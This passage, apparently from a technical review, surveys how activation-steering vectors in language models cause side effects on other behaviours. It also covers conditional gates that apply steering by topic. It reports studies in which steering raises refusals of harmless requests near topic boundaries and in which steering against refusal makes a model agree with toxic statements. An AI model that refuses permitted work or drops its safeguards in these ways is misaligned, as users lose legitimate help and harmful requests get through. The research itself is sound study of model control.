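$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{d \in Q}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.85 gives an effectiveness of 25%. Entanglement is the average size of the changes on other datasets, with extra weight on large changes. If steering changes one of four other datasets by 20 points and leaves the other three unchanged, the entanglement is 10 points, though the unweighted average is 5.

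The next table gives the entanglement between kinds of behaviour, in percentage points, combined over the three models and five steering methods. Social behaviours include sycophancy and trying to prolong the conversation. Honesty covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts a text when rephrasing it.

| Affected behaviour | Steering to reduce refusal | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
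|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning barely changed, whichever behaviour the researchers steered, while moral judgement and social behaviours changed the most. To limit general disturbance, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Even with the filter, steering still caused large changes in related behaviours.

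Because entanglement squares each change, random noise always raises it. The tests of social behaviour are especially noisy, since each has only about 110 prompts and their automatic judge agrees with people less well than the benchmark's other judges. But noise should improve scores about as often as it worsens them. When the researchers reduced refusal, changes for the worse accounted for 99% of the entanglement with social behaviours, so noise can't explain that result. The shares were 62% for steering against hallucination and 67% for steering against bias, so noise could explain more of the entanglement in those cases.

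The evidence that steering leaves reasoning intact is also limited. The main reasoning tests are multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, so they can't detect errors in a long chain of reasoning. Scores also changed little on a test of reasoning over long documents, but Llama scored only 26.1% on it before steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The single-token format can't fully explain the stable reasoning scores, though, because the moral questions used the same format and those answers changed much more.

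#### How much depends on the model and the method

Side effects that appeared in one model were often absent or reversed in another. Reducing refusal made Llama much more willing to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral questions, but it had a negligible effect on both in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts across the models were 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

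Some links between behaviours were the opposite of what one would expect. In a separate experiment, Siu and colleagues used steering to improve Llama's moral judgement by up to 21.2%. With two of the methods, the model also contradicted its source texts less often, but it invented more facts and became more biased, both explicitly and implicitly.

No method was best everywhere. For refusal, the two methods that removed a direction from the activations had the best ratios of effectiveness to entanglement, between 4.6 and 9.7, while the three that added a vector scored between −0.7 and 0.9. For bias, one of the vector methods reached ratios above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, but no method was more than 20% effective. A high ratio can make weak steering look precise, as with the vector for odd and even numbers in Billa's experiments. The best methods were mostly the same across model sizes in the Qwen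 family, so tests on a small model may give some guidance about a larger one in the same family.

Two vectors with the same purpose can have opposite side effects. In Llama, two of the methods improved factual accuracy by roughly half, but one also reduced contradictions of the source text while the other increased them. Users therefore have to measure the side effects of the particular vector they intend to use, because they can't infer them from a purpose such as steering against invented facts.

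### What a single score can hide

Combining side effects into one number makes methods easier to rank, but always loses information. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* scales each of its eleven measures of side effects by its range, then averages them into one composite score. One trained method, A-PSR, raised the concept score in Gemma-2-2B by 1.20 out of a possible 2, with a composite side effect of 0.11. A composite that low can hide severe deterioration on one measure. If one measure deteriorated across its entire range and the other ten stayed the same, the composite would be $1/11 \approx 0.09$. The paper also reports that the ranking of methods changes from one kind of side effect to another.

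*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses another measure, the net steering effect, which compares pairs of answers, one steered and one not. The target effect is the probability that a judge finds more of the intended value in the steered answer, and spillover is the same probability averaged over the other values. The net effect is the target effect minus spillover. If the target effect is 80% and spillover is 75%, the net effect is only 5 percentage points, and the vector has mostly strengthened all the values together.

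Measuring spillover is a good way to detect a vector that strengthens everything. It can miss a vector that strengthens some neighbouring values and weakens others, because the opposing changes cancel and spillover stays near the neutral 50%. Siu and colleagues' entanglement score would detect both, but it doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration, so they also split it into harmful and beneficial parts. Across the main experiments, 515 of 990 changes were harmful and 343 were beneficial, but the harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of total entanglement because they tended to be larger.

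A good score on the target behaviour can also come from a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering pretrained and fine-tuned models away from stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which was not visible in the aggregate scores.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

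In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) avoided summary scores by measuring every pair of 67 behaviours and keeping the whole table. The behaviours range from coding habits to emotional support and safety. The team computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen model. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for.

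For each of these vectors, they first found the range of strengths that left the text intact. They then steered at five strengths within that range, using requests chosen so that many different behaviours could appear. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This produced about 128,000 answers and more than 8 million scores for each model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector on average. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of usable strengths, on a scale three points wide. But in the two larger models, the strongest tenth exceeded 0.76 points, a quarter of the scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects don't come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. The number of side effects varied greatly between vectors.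 In the smallest model, a vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while one for detecting harmful intent affected only 9.

The side effects were correlated. A single pattern, roughly whether answers are elaborate or terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the table. This is encouraging because a user might measure and correct this one effect instead of dozens. However, about half of the significant side effects barely changed when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern from their data.

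#### Why comparing vectors doesn't predict the side effects

Ong and colleagues found that the cosines between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. This suggests that side effects don't come only from overlap between the vectors. Researchers have used a low cosine with the refusal direction as a safety check, but it did not show that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

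The cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't predict side effects well because it is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

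A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that steering vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$ are orthogonal, and that the later layers detect the two behaviours with different vectors, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$v_A = (1, 0), \quad v_B = (0, 1), \quad r_A = (1, -0.5), \quad r_B = (0.5, 1)$$

Adding $v_A$ or $v_B$ changes its own behaviour by 1, so both vectors would pass a test of their intended effects. Although their cosine is zero, adding $v_A$ also changes behaviour B by $r_B \cdot v_A = 0.5$, and adding $v_B$ changes behaviour A by $r_A \cdot v_B = -0.5$.

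Ong and colleagues obtained better predictions by learning a map, from ordinary text, that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. They passed the steering vector through this map and applied a probe for each behaviour to the result. The method needs no steered text. For the side effects it flagged as likely to be large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases.

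A probe that can't steer a behaviour may still be useful for control by helping to predict which vectors will disturb that behaviour. Up to a third of these predictions are wrong, though, so the method is better suited to deciding what to test first than to replacing tests.

### Protecting related behaviours explicitly

Much of this evidence comes from vectors that were not designed to leave related behaviours unchanged, so a defender of representation engineering can reply that users should specify the behaviours they want to protect when they make the vector.

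Goyal and Daumé tested this reply. For overrefusal, they made one set of vectors only from examples of the target behaviour. For a second set, they expanded the examples of desired behaviour to include harmful requests paired with refusals. The results in the earlier table come from the second, protected set and from partial orthogonalisation, which has protection built in.

Adding the examples hardly helped. For the difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1, the average loss on the robustness test was 17.4 points without the examples and 17.2 with them. The directly optimised vector's loss fell from 22.5 to 12.3 points, but the vector also lost nearly all of its intended effect. Without the examples, it raised compliance with harmless requests from a new dataset by about 30 points on average; with them, it lowered compliance by about 1.

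Partial orthogonalisation did better. If $w_f$ is the direction for mistaken refusals and $w_t$ is the direction for justified ones, scaled to length 1, the method computes

$$w = w_f - \lambda\,(w_t \cdot w_f)\,w_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the overlap to remove. It then removes the model's activation along $w$. The average loss on the robustness test was 14.0 points, compared with 17.5 for an unprotected difference of means, so it avoided about a fifth of the loss. It also preserved ordinary refusals in all four models, apart from a small and insignificant drop in one. Compliance with harmless requests rose by less than with the difference of means on the original dataset, but by more on the new one.

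#### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Later methods remove a harmful part of the vector while keeping most of the intended effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) optimises vectors to remove the part that weakens a model's safety. The altered vectors retained an average of 105% of the original effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 113% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 88% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Figures above 100% mean that the removed part had been reducing the intended effect. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the part of a vector that diverts the model's attention from the tokens it was focusing on, and retains over 95% of the steering effect. The removed part was only a small fraction of the vector's length.

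These figures are good evidence that some side effects are incidental to the vector and that a user can remove them with little loss. However, side effects on safety and attention may be easier to remove than side effects on a neighbouring domain. A vector can change a personality trait without weakening refusals, but a vector for medical advice may need some of the same content as one for legal advice, such as consent, liability and confidentiality.

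*OPIUM* (2026) shows a problem that can arise when the target and the protected behaviour share content. Its method optimises a vector to imitate the steered model on prompts where steering is useful, and a safer reference model on prompts where steering does harm. The paper gives the example of a vector that makes a model answer in another language. The user wants the steered model to refuse harmful requests in that language, but the reference model refuses them in English, so training the vector to imitate those refusals can push the model back towards English. Each new vector also needs its own optimisation.

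The small example above suggests that making two vectors orthogonal may not separate their effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this by taking the vector for a targeted behaviour and removing, at every layer, its entire component along the direction for an untargeted one. The altered vector still produced the targeted behaviour, but it could also produce the untargeted one. Overlap between the two directions therefore did not fully explain the off-target effect.

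#### Protecting behaviours that nobody has listed

All of these methods require the user to know what to protect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) tries to protect everything else at once. It treats other concepts as a population of directions $f$ and looks for a new activation $x$ that reaches the desired amount of the target concept while changing the others as little as possible. The quantity to minimise is the average squared change along those directions:

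$$\mathbb{E}_f\left[\left(f \cdot (x - h)\right)^2\right] = (x - h)^\top C\,(x - h), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_f\left[f f^\top\right]$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions other concepts tend to use. The method moves the activation along the less-used directions where it can. If the other concepts use all directions equally, the best solution is the smallest change that reaches the target.

This removes the need for a list of behaviours, but it minimises an average. Someone controlling medical advice may care much more about a change in legal advice than about equally large changes in a hundred unrelated concepts, but the average gives legal advice no extra weight. To add that weight, a user would need to know which directions the model uses for legal advice. These may differ from the direction that steers it, as in the small example.

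With forty domains, each vector must leave the model's behaviour in the other 39 unchanged, so the user would need suitable examples or directions for all of them. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that ordinary examples from each domain would not be enough. They made their vectors using examples of the behaviour to protect, and the vectors mostly preserved it on similar inputs, but not on inputs of a different kind. The examples would therefore also have to include questions that mix domains.

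## Off-target effects in ordinary text, and steering only when the topic is present

Ordinary text often mixes domains. A hospital's letter to a patient may explain a dose, ask for consent and give directions to the car park. But researchers usually design contrast pairs and multiple-choice questions so that each item concerns one behaviour, and the model often answers with a single token.

Most ordinary passages are unrelated to the domain a given vector controls. If 1% of the passages a model writes concern medicine, a medical vector that is always on affects 99 irrelevant passages for every relevant one. Suppose it improves the relevant passage by 10 points on some quality scale and makes each of the others worse by 0.2 points. The total loss is then 19.8 points, about twice the gain, even though 0.2 points would be too small to notice in a single passage.

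Small changes can also build up over a long answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from. For a whole answer of $T$ tokens, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text that could come before it:

$$K_{\text{answer}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[K_t\right]$$

Sadeghi and Becker limited steering to 0.0028 nats for the next token. If every token in a 500-token answer reached that limit, the total would be 1.4 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, steering can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats. That is about 0.04 for one token and 0.84 for the whole answer. A limit that keeps the effect on the next token small can therefore still allow a large change over a whole answer, although the actual change could be far smaller.

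### What the usual measures miss

Most studies that check running text use perplexity. If the model gives probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to each token of an existing text, given the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 16 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

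This average may change very little even when steering damages a small part of the text. If steering doubled the perplexity of the 1% of a text that concerns medicine and left the rest unchanged, overall perplexity would rise by only 0.7%, because $2^{0.01} \approx 1.007$.

Perplexity can even improve while the model gets worse at something else. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) steered a small Gemma 3 model away from toxic language. One version of their method lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences from 16.06 to 15.47, but it also lowered the average probability the model gave to the right answer on MMLU, from 0.586 to 0.571.

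Some researchers instead measure the perplexity of the steered model's own output, which partly depends on the kind of text. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, controlled reading level and politeness by changing token scores rather than activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method hit both targets more often than prompting did. Its output had 26% lower perplexity than prompted output in the reading-level test and 40% higher perplexity in the politeness test. Repetitive output can also have low perplexity, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

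The KL divergence on neutral text compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so an improvement in one place can't cancel a loss in another. However, the model only predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Perplexity on existing text has the same limitation.

Bas and Novak's comparison of 50 behaviours uses a judge model to grade the coherence of steered answers. But a coherent answer can still contain an invented fact or omit evidence that the unsteered model would have given.

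Multiple-choice tests are the most likely to miss off-target effects. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported that such benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. This could happen because the test compares only the scores of a few letters at one position. If steering adds 3 to the score of "wedding" and nothing to the scores of A, B, C and D, the model chooses the same letter as before. In a written answer, the same change multiplies the odds of "wedding" by about 20 at every token.

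### How steering changes the style of an answer

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how steering changed the models' written answers. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with difference-of-means vectors for 11 behaviours, such as conscientiousness and wealth-seeking, at eight strengths each.

To decide what to measure, they had another language model describe how the answers differed in each of 288 pairs, one steered and one unsteered. It listed 1,028 features, many of them duplicates. They merged these into 26 and kept the 15 on which the model's scores agreed well enough with a person's, though for 12 of the 15 the agreement was only moderate (an average weighted kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model then scored every answer on each of the 15 features as 0 (absent), 1 (moderate) or 2 (strong).

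Steering changed the scores significantly in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature (86%). In the tests of each feature, answers became more ambiguous in 94% of cases, more contradictory in 91%, more metaphorical in 76% and more repetitive in 61%. Formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%, and the use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. The effect on other features depended on the model. For example, steering increased the number of reasoning steps in Qwen's answers but reduced it in Llama's and Gemma's.

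With so many answers, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so Adarsh and colleagues also report an effect size. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the scores moved in one direction. For ambiguity, it averaged about 0.8 in the direction of more ambiguity. If all the changes were equally large, this would mean that 90% of the answers that changed became more ambiguous and 10% became less so. The effect size doesn't measure how many answers changed. Ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor were all rare, each appearing in fewer than 15% of the pairs in the sample that a person checked.

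Perplexity would have been a poor way to find any of this. Its correlation with the 15 features never exceeded 0.38.

The study's questions concerned the steered behaviours, such as whether to take a million dollars today or a billion in a year, so some of the shifts may be part of the behaviour rather than side effects. For example, a model steered to be more willing to use physical force will probably also use stronger evaluative language. The results show that steering changes the style of relevant answers in many ways, but they don't show how it affects text in unrelated domains, such as a letter about car parking.

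#### Correcting the style with a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the changes with more steering. For a feature such as formality, they computed a vector $v_d$ from unsteered answers, as the average activation of those scored 2 minus the average of those scored 0. They added it to the behaviour vector $v_b$:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\, v_b \pm k|\alpha|\, v_d$$

The sign depends on whether steering had removed the feature or introduced it, and $k$ sets the strength of the correction. Adding $v_d$ at a different layer worked about as well as this version, and so did removing the part of $v_d$ along $v_b$.

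The test covered six features and used only answers that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other. The correction restored the original score in about 78% of these answers. It worked best for evaluative language (93%) and worst for repetition (48%). It succeeded more often at removing a feature that steering had introduced (83%) than at restoring one that steering had removed (74%). This difference was clearest for reasoning (96% against 63%), perhaps because a vector can cut an explanation short more easily than it can supply the missing steps.

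The intended behaviour survived in about 93% of the successful corrections. Among all answers, slightly less than three quarters had both the original style and the intended behaviour. The lowest rate was for adding formality in Qwen, where 61% of the successful corrections kept the behaviour.

These figures are probably better than a user would get. Adarsh and colleagues increased $k$ step by step for each answer and stopped at the first value that restored the score, which gave every answer seven to nine chances to succeed. A user would have to choose $k$ in advance and detect which answers needed correcting. Like other multiple-choice tests, the test for whether the behaviour survived checks which of two prepared answers the model prefers, not what it writes. People who read 484 of the successfully corrected answers found no visible defects in 74% and repetition in 16%.

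Adarsh and colleagues steered at layers where the vectors for behaviour and style were almost orthogonal, but steering still changed the style. This agrees with Ong and colleagues' finding that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to side effects. Correcting just three features of style in each of forty domains might require up to 120 additional vectors, each of which can have its own side effects.

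### Tests on natural documents

Few studies steer a model while it works on documents that mix topics. Most studies that use natural text use it only to measure perplexity on sentences from Wikipedia or the web.

Braun and Eickhoff's work on summaries comes closest to a realistic test. They steered 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters as the models summarized messenger conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The news articles are especially relevant because each comes with two reference summaries that focus on different topics. A model can therefore write a good summary about either topic, and steering has to change how much the summary covers each one.

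In the smallest Llama model, steering towards a topic at strength 1 raised the topic's score from 0.14 to 0.16, the same score as asking for the topic in the prompt. Strength 2 raised it to 0.25. Beyond strength 2, summary quality fell substantially in all the models. As strength increased, the summaries began to include invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and then became repetitive. Invented facts were more common when the vector controlled sentiment than readability. Larger models withstood strong steering better.

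Readers can catch such inventions more easily in summaries than in open-ended answers, because they can check a summary against its source. Braun and Eickhoff measured overlap with the reference summaries, as well as perplexity and repetition. When they steered sentiment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap stayed steady up to a strength of 1.5 in either direction.

They also found encouraging evidence for the third premise, that directions stay separate. Steering one of the four properties they controlled (topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity) generally didn't change the others. However, steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, though steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. But these four properties are much less alike than medicine and law.

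### A gate for each topic

An always-on vector will disturb unrelated text, so a defender of representation engineering can propose a gate that tests each input and applies the vector only if the topic is present. Probes suit this task because they are best at detection. A direction that detects medical text but can't steer the model's output on medicine may still be good enough for deciding when to apply another vector that can.

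Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed the method that later work usually compares itself with, known as CAST. It uses one vector $c$ to detect a condition and another, $v$, to change the behaviour. Apart from a non-linear adjustment, the rule is

$$h \;\to\; \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \dfrac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|} > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

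The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and the condition vector. A search over the training prompts selects the layer, the threshold $\theta$, and whether the score must be above or below $\theta$.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether gated steering could make models refuse harmful requests. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. In the two other models for which they give exact figures, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.8 and 2.2 percentage points. Without the gate, the same kind of vector made models refuse requests indiscriminately, including harmless ones.

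Lee and colleagues then built separate gates for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health consultations, and combined them into rules such as "if the request concerns hate speech or legal opinions, refuse". This is close to what a user with many domains wants, but they didn't test overlapping topics. They made the prompts by rewriting everyday instructions to concern one of the five topics each, so none was meant to concern both health and law, for example. Even so, when they made a model refuse everything outside one permitted topic, the rule worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because legal opinions were closer in meaning to the other categories.

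Another problem is that topics change within a text. Lee and colleagues describe a gate that, once it fires, keeps the vector on for the rest of the text. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the software Lee and colleagues published checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. The medical gate therefore never fires if a request about a holiday leads to an answer that turns to malaria tablets, and the medical vector stays on if the answer starts with the tablets and moves on to hotels.

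#### Letting the strength follow the text

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the on–off switch with a strength that varies from token to token. For a method that adds a vector, the rule is

$$h \;\to\; h + g(h)\,\lambda v, \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is an overall strength, and $g$ is the output of a probe, between 0 and 1. A separate probe at each layer learns to distinguish text that needs steering from text that doesn't, and 32 sentences of each kind are enough to train it. The researchers train each probe on the average activation of each sentence, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, and then apply it to every token.

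The table compares the methods by the lowest toxicity, in percent, that each could reach while raising perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. Toxicity was measured on completions of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

| | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
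| On–off gate of Lee and colleagues | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Difference of means, strength set for each token | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Varying the steering strength helped in all three models, though in Gemma the gain over always-on steering was small. The on–off gate did much worse in Gemma than no gate, so a gate can weaken control as well as protect unrelated text. The budget of a 5% rise in perplexity is also less strict than it sounds, because perplexity could double on 7% of the text without exceeding it.

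In one of their examples, gating protected unrelated text but not text about the steered topic. They steered a model away from bananas and then gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With the vector always on, the story turned into a discussion of computer code. When the gate varied the strength, the text remained a story, even though the overall strength was twice as high. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the same gated method avoided bananas by producing nonsense such as "He lives in the file".

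Fereidouni and colleagues also choose which coordinates of the activation to change. Their method leaves a coordinate alone if it doesn't distinguish the unwanted concept from other text, or if its current value already looks more typical of the wanted kind of text. This addresses the criticism that a fixed vector changes every activation by the same amount, whatever it already contains. In Gemma 3, with limits on the loss of general ability, adding this method to the varying strength described above reduced the toxic share of completions from 3.52% to 0.48%, compared with 6.52% without steering.

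Removing subjects was harder. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to keep seven ordinary concepts, such as football, babies and churches, out of the text. These are closer than toxicity to the domains people want to control. Within similar limits, the on–off gate left the concepts at 65% of their original level in Gemma, and adding their method reduced this to 49%. In a small Qwen model, the figures were 67% and 61%.

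### Why accurate gates are often wrong when they fire

Suppose a gate has 99% sensitivity, so it fires on 99% of passages about its topic, and 99% specificity, so it stays off for 99% of the rest. If the topic appears in 1% of passages, then out of 10,000 passages 100 concern the topic, and the gate fires on 99 of them. It also fires on 99 of the other 9,900. Half of its firings are mistakes. In general, the share of firings that are correct is

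$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $q$ the specificity and $\pi$ the share of passages that concern the topic.

False alarms become more common as gates are added. If each gate fires wrongly on 1% of off-topic passages and the gates err independently, the probability that at least one fires on a passage about none of the topics is $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ with 20 gates and 63% with 100.

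The harm from a false alarm depends on what the steering vector does. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) tested this by steering a speech model at the wrong moments while it answered questions. Answers got worse gradually as false alarms became more frequent, so an occasional one did little damage. A single false alarm does more harm when the vector makes the model refuse, because the user can lose the whole answer.

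#### Choosing the threshold

Most probes are less accurate than a gate with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Such a gate needs an AUROC of about 0.9995 if scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment reached 0.96 to 0.98. Subjects such as medicine may be easier to detect. The next table shows how well a gate with an AUROC of 0.98 could perform on a topic found in 1% of passages.

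| Specificity | Sensitivity | Share of firings that are correct | Chance that at least one of 20 gates fires on an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 15% | 64% |
| 99% | 72% | 42% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 43% | 81% | 2% |

A stricter threshold reduces steering on unrelated text but misses more of the relevant passages. A user who only wants a more formal tone in legal answers could choose the last row. Someone who wants to keep a model from recommending drug doses can't use a gate that misses 57% of the relevant passages, and would have to accept many false alarms instead.

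The choice is harder for long answers if a gate checks every token and stays on once it has fired. If such a gate fired wrongly at one token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would be wrongly on by the end of about 5% of 500-token answers.

#### Errors that aren't independent

Twenty gates, each with 99% specificity, produce an average of 0.2 false alarms per unrelated passage, whether or not their errors coincide. If the errors never coincide, 20% of unrelated passages set off one gate each. If they always coincide, only 1% of passages set off any gate, but those passages set off all twenty. If each vector is half as long as the activation, as in the earlier example of crowding, adding all twenty would reduce the original activation's share to 41%.

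Errors are also likely to cluster by subject. Suppose that 5% of non-legal passages are about medicine, and that a legal gate fires on a fifth of those and on no other non-legal text. It then fires on $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$ of non-legal passages, so its specificity is 99%. A user who tested the gate on a random sample of text would approve it, but it would apply the legal vector to one in five medical passages.

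Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, found errors of this kind. They steered models to refuse harmful requests the models had previously answered, then tried harmless requests with the same structure or key words. With Lee and colleagues' gate, refusals of these harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 29.2% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 1.2% to 23.2% in a small Gemma model. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.07 and 0.52 percentage points, respectively. Lee and colleagues had seen refusals rise by only about 1 to 2 points on ordinary harmless requests. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that a gate's error rate can be more than ten times as high near the boundary of its topic, where overlapping domains meet.

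A steering method can also try to protect ordinary requests without a threshold. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a matrix that turns each activation into a steering vector, and restricts the matrix to directions that are almost absent from the activations of ordinary requests, so it barely steers them. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal of disguised harmful requests from 48% to 92%, while accuracy on the two maths tests rose slightly. But *AlphaSteer* used about 14,000 ordinary requests to find those directions, including maths problems. With forty domains, a user would need a good sample of all the requests that each vector should not affect.

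#### What graded strength changes

Graded strength replaces occasional full-strength mistakes with a small push on nearly all text. If twenty probes each give an unrelated passage a value of 0.02, and their vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the combined push is only $0.02 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.09$ times as long as one full vector. That may well be too small to affect the later layers. Uncertain probes are more of a problem, because they give values near 0.5 and so apply about half the vector.

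The base rate matters here too. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train their probes on equal numbers of texts that do and don't need steering, so a value of 0.5 means that the evidence favours neither. If only 1% of real passages concern the topic, the odds that a passage does are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{g}{1-g} \times \frac{1}{99}$$

A probe value of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of only 50%. When they decide which coordinates to steer, Fereidouni and colleagues also treat the wanted and unwanted concepts as equally likely in advance.

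One can correct for this by subtracting $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ from the probe's score before converting it to a strength. The correction also weakens steering on relevant passages, so one with a value of 0.99 would be steered half as strongly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a relevant passage than to disturb an unrelated one. Someone who knows this and the base rate for each domain can set each probe accordingly, though both may change when the model gets new users.

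#### Passages that belong to two domains

Gates ease the crowding problem. If a typical passage concerns two of forty domains and the gates work well, only two vectors are added to the activation.

Gating doesn't determine how two steering vectors interact when both of their topics are present. The question about an employer reading a worker's medical file should trigger both the medical gate and the legal gate, and even perfect gates would apply both vectors to every token that concerns both subjects. Lee and colleagues met a simple form of this problem when they used some gates to add refusals and others to remove them. Combining the rules often made the added refusals less effective, because the conditions could conflict.
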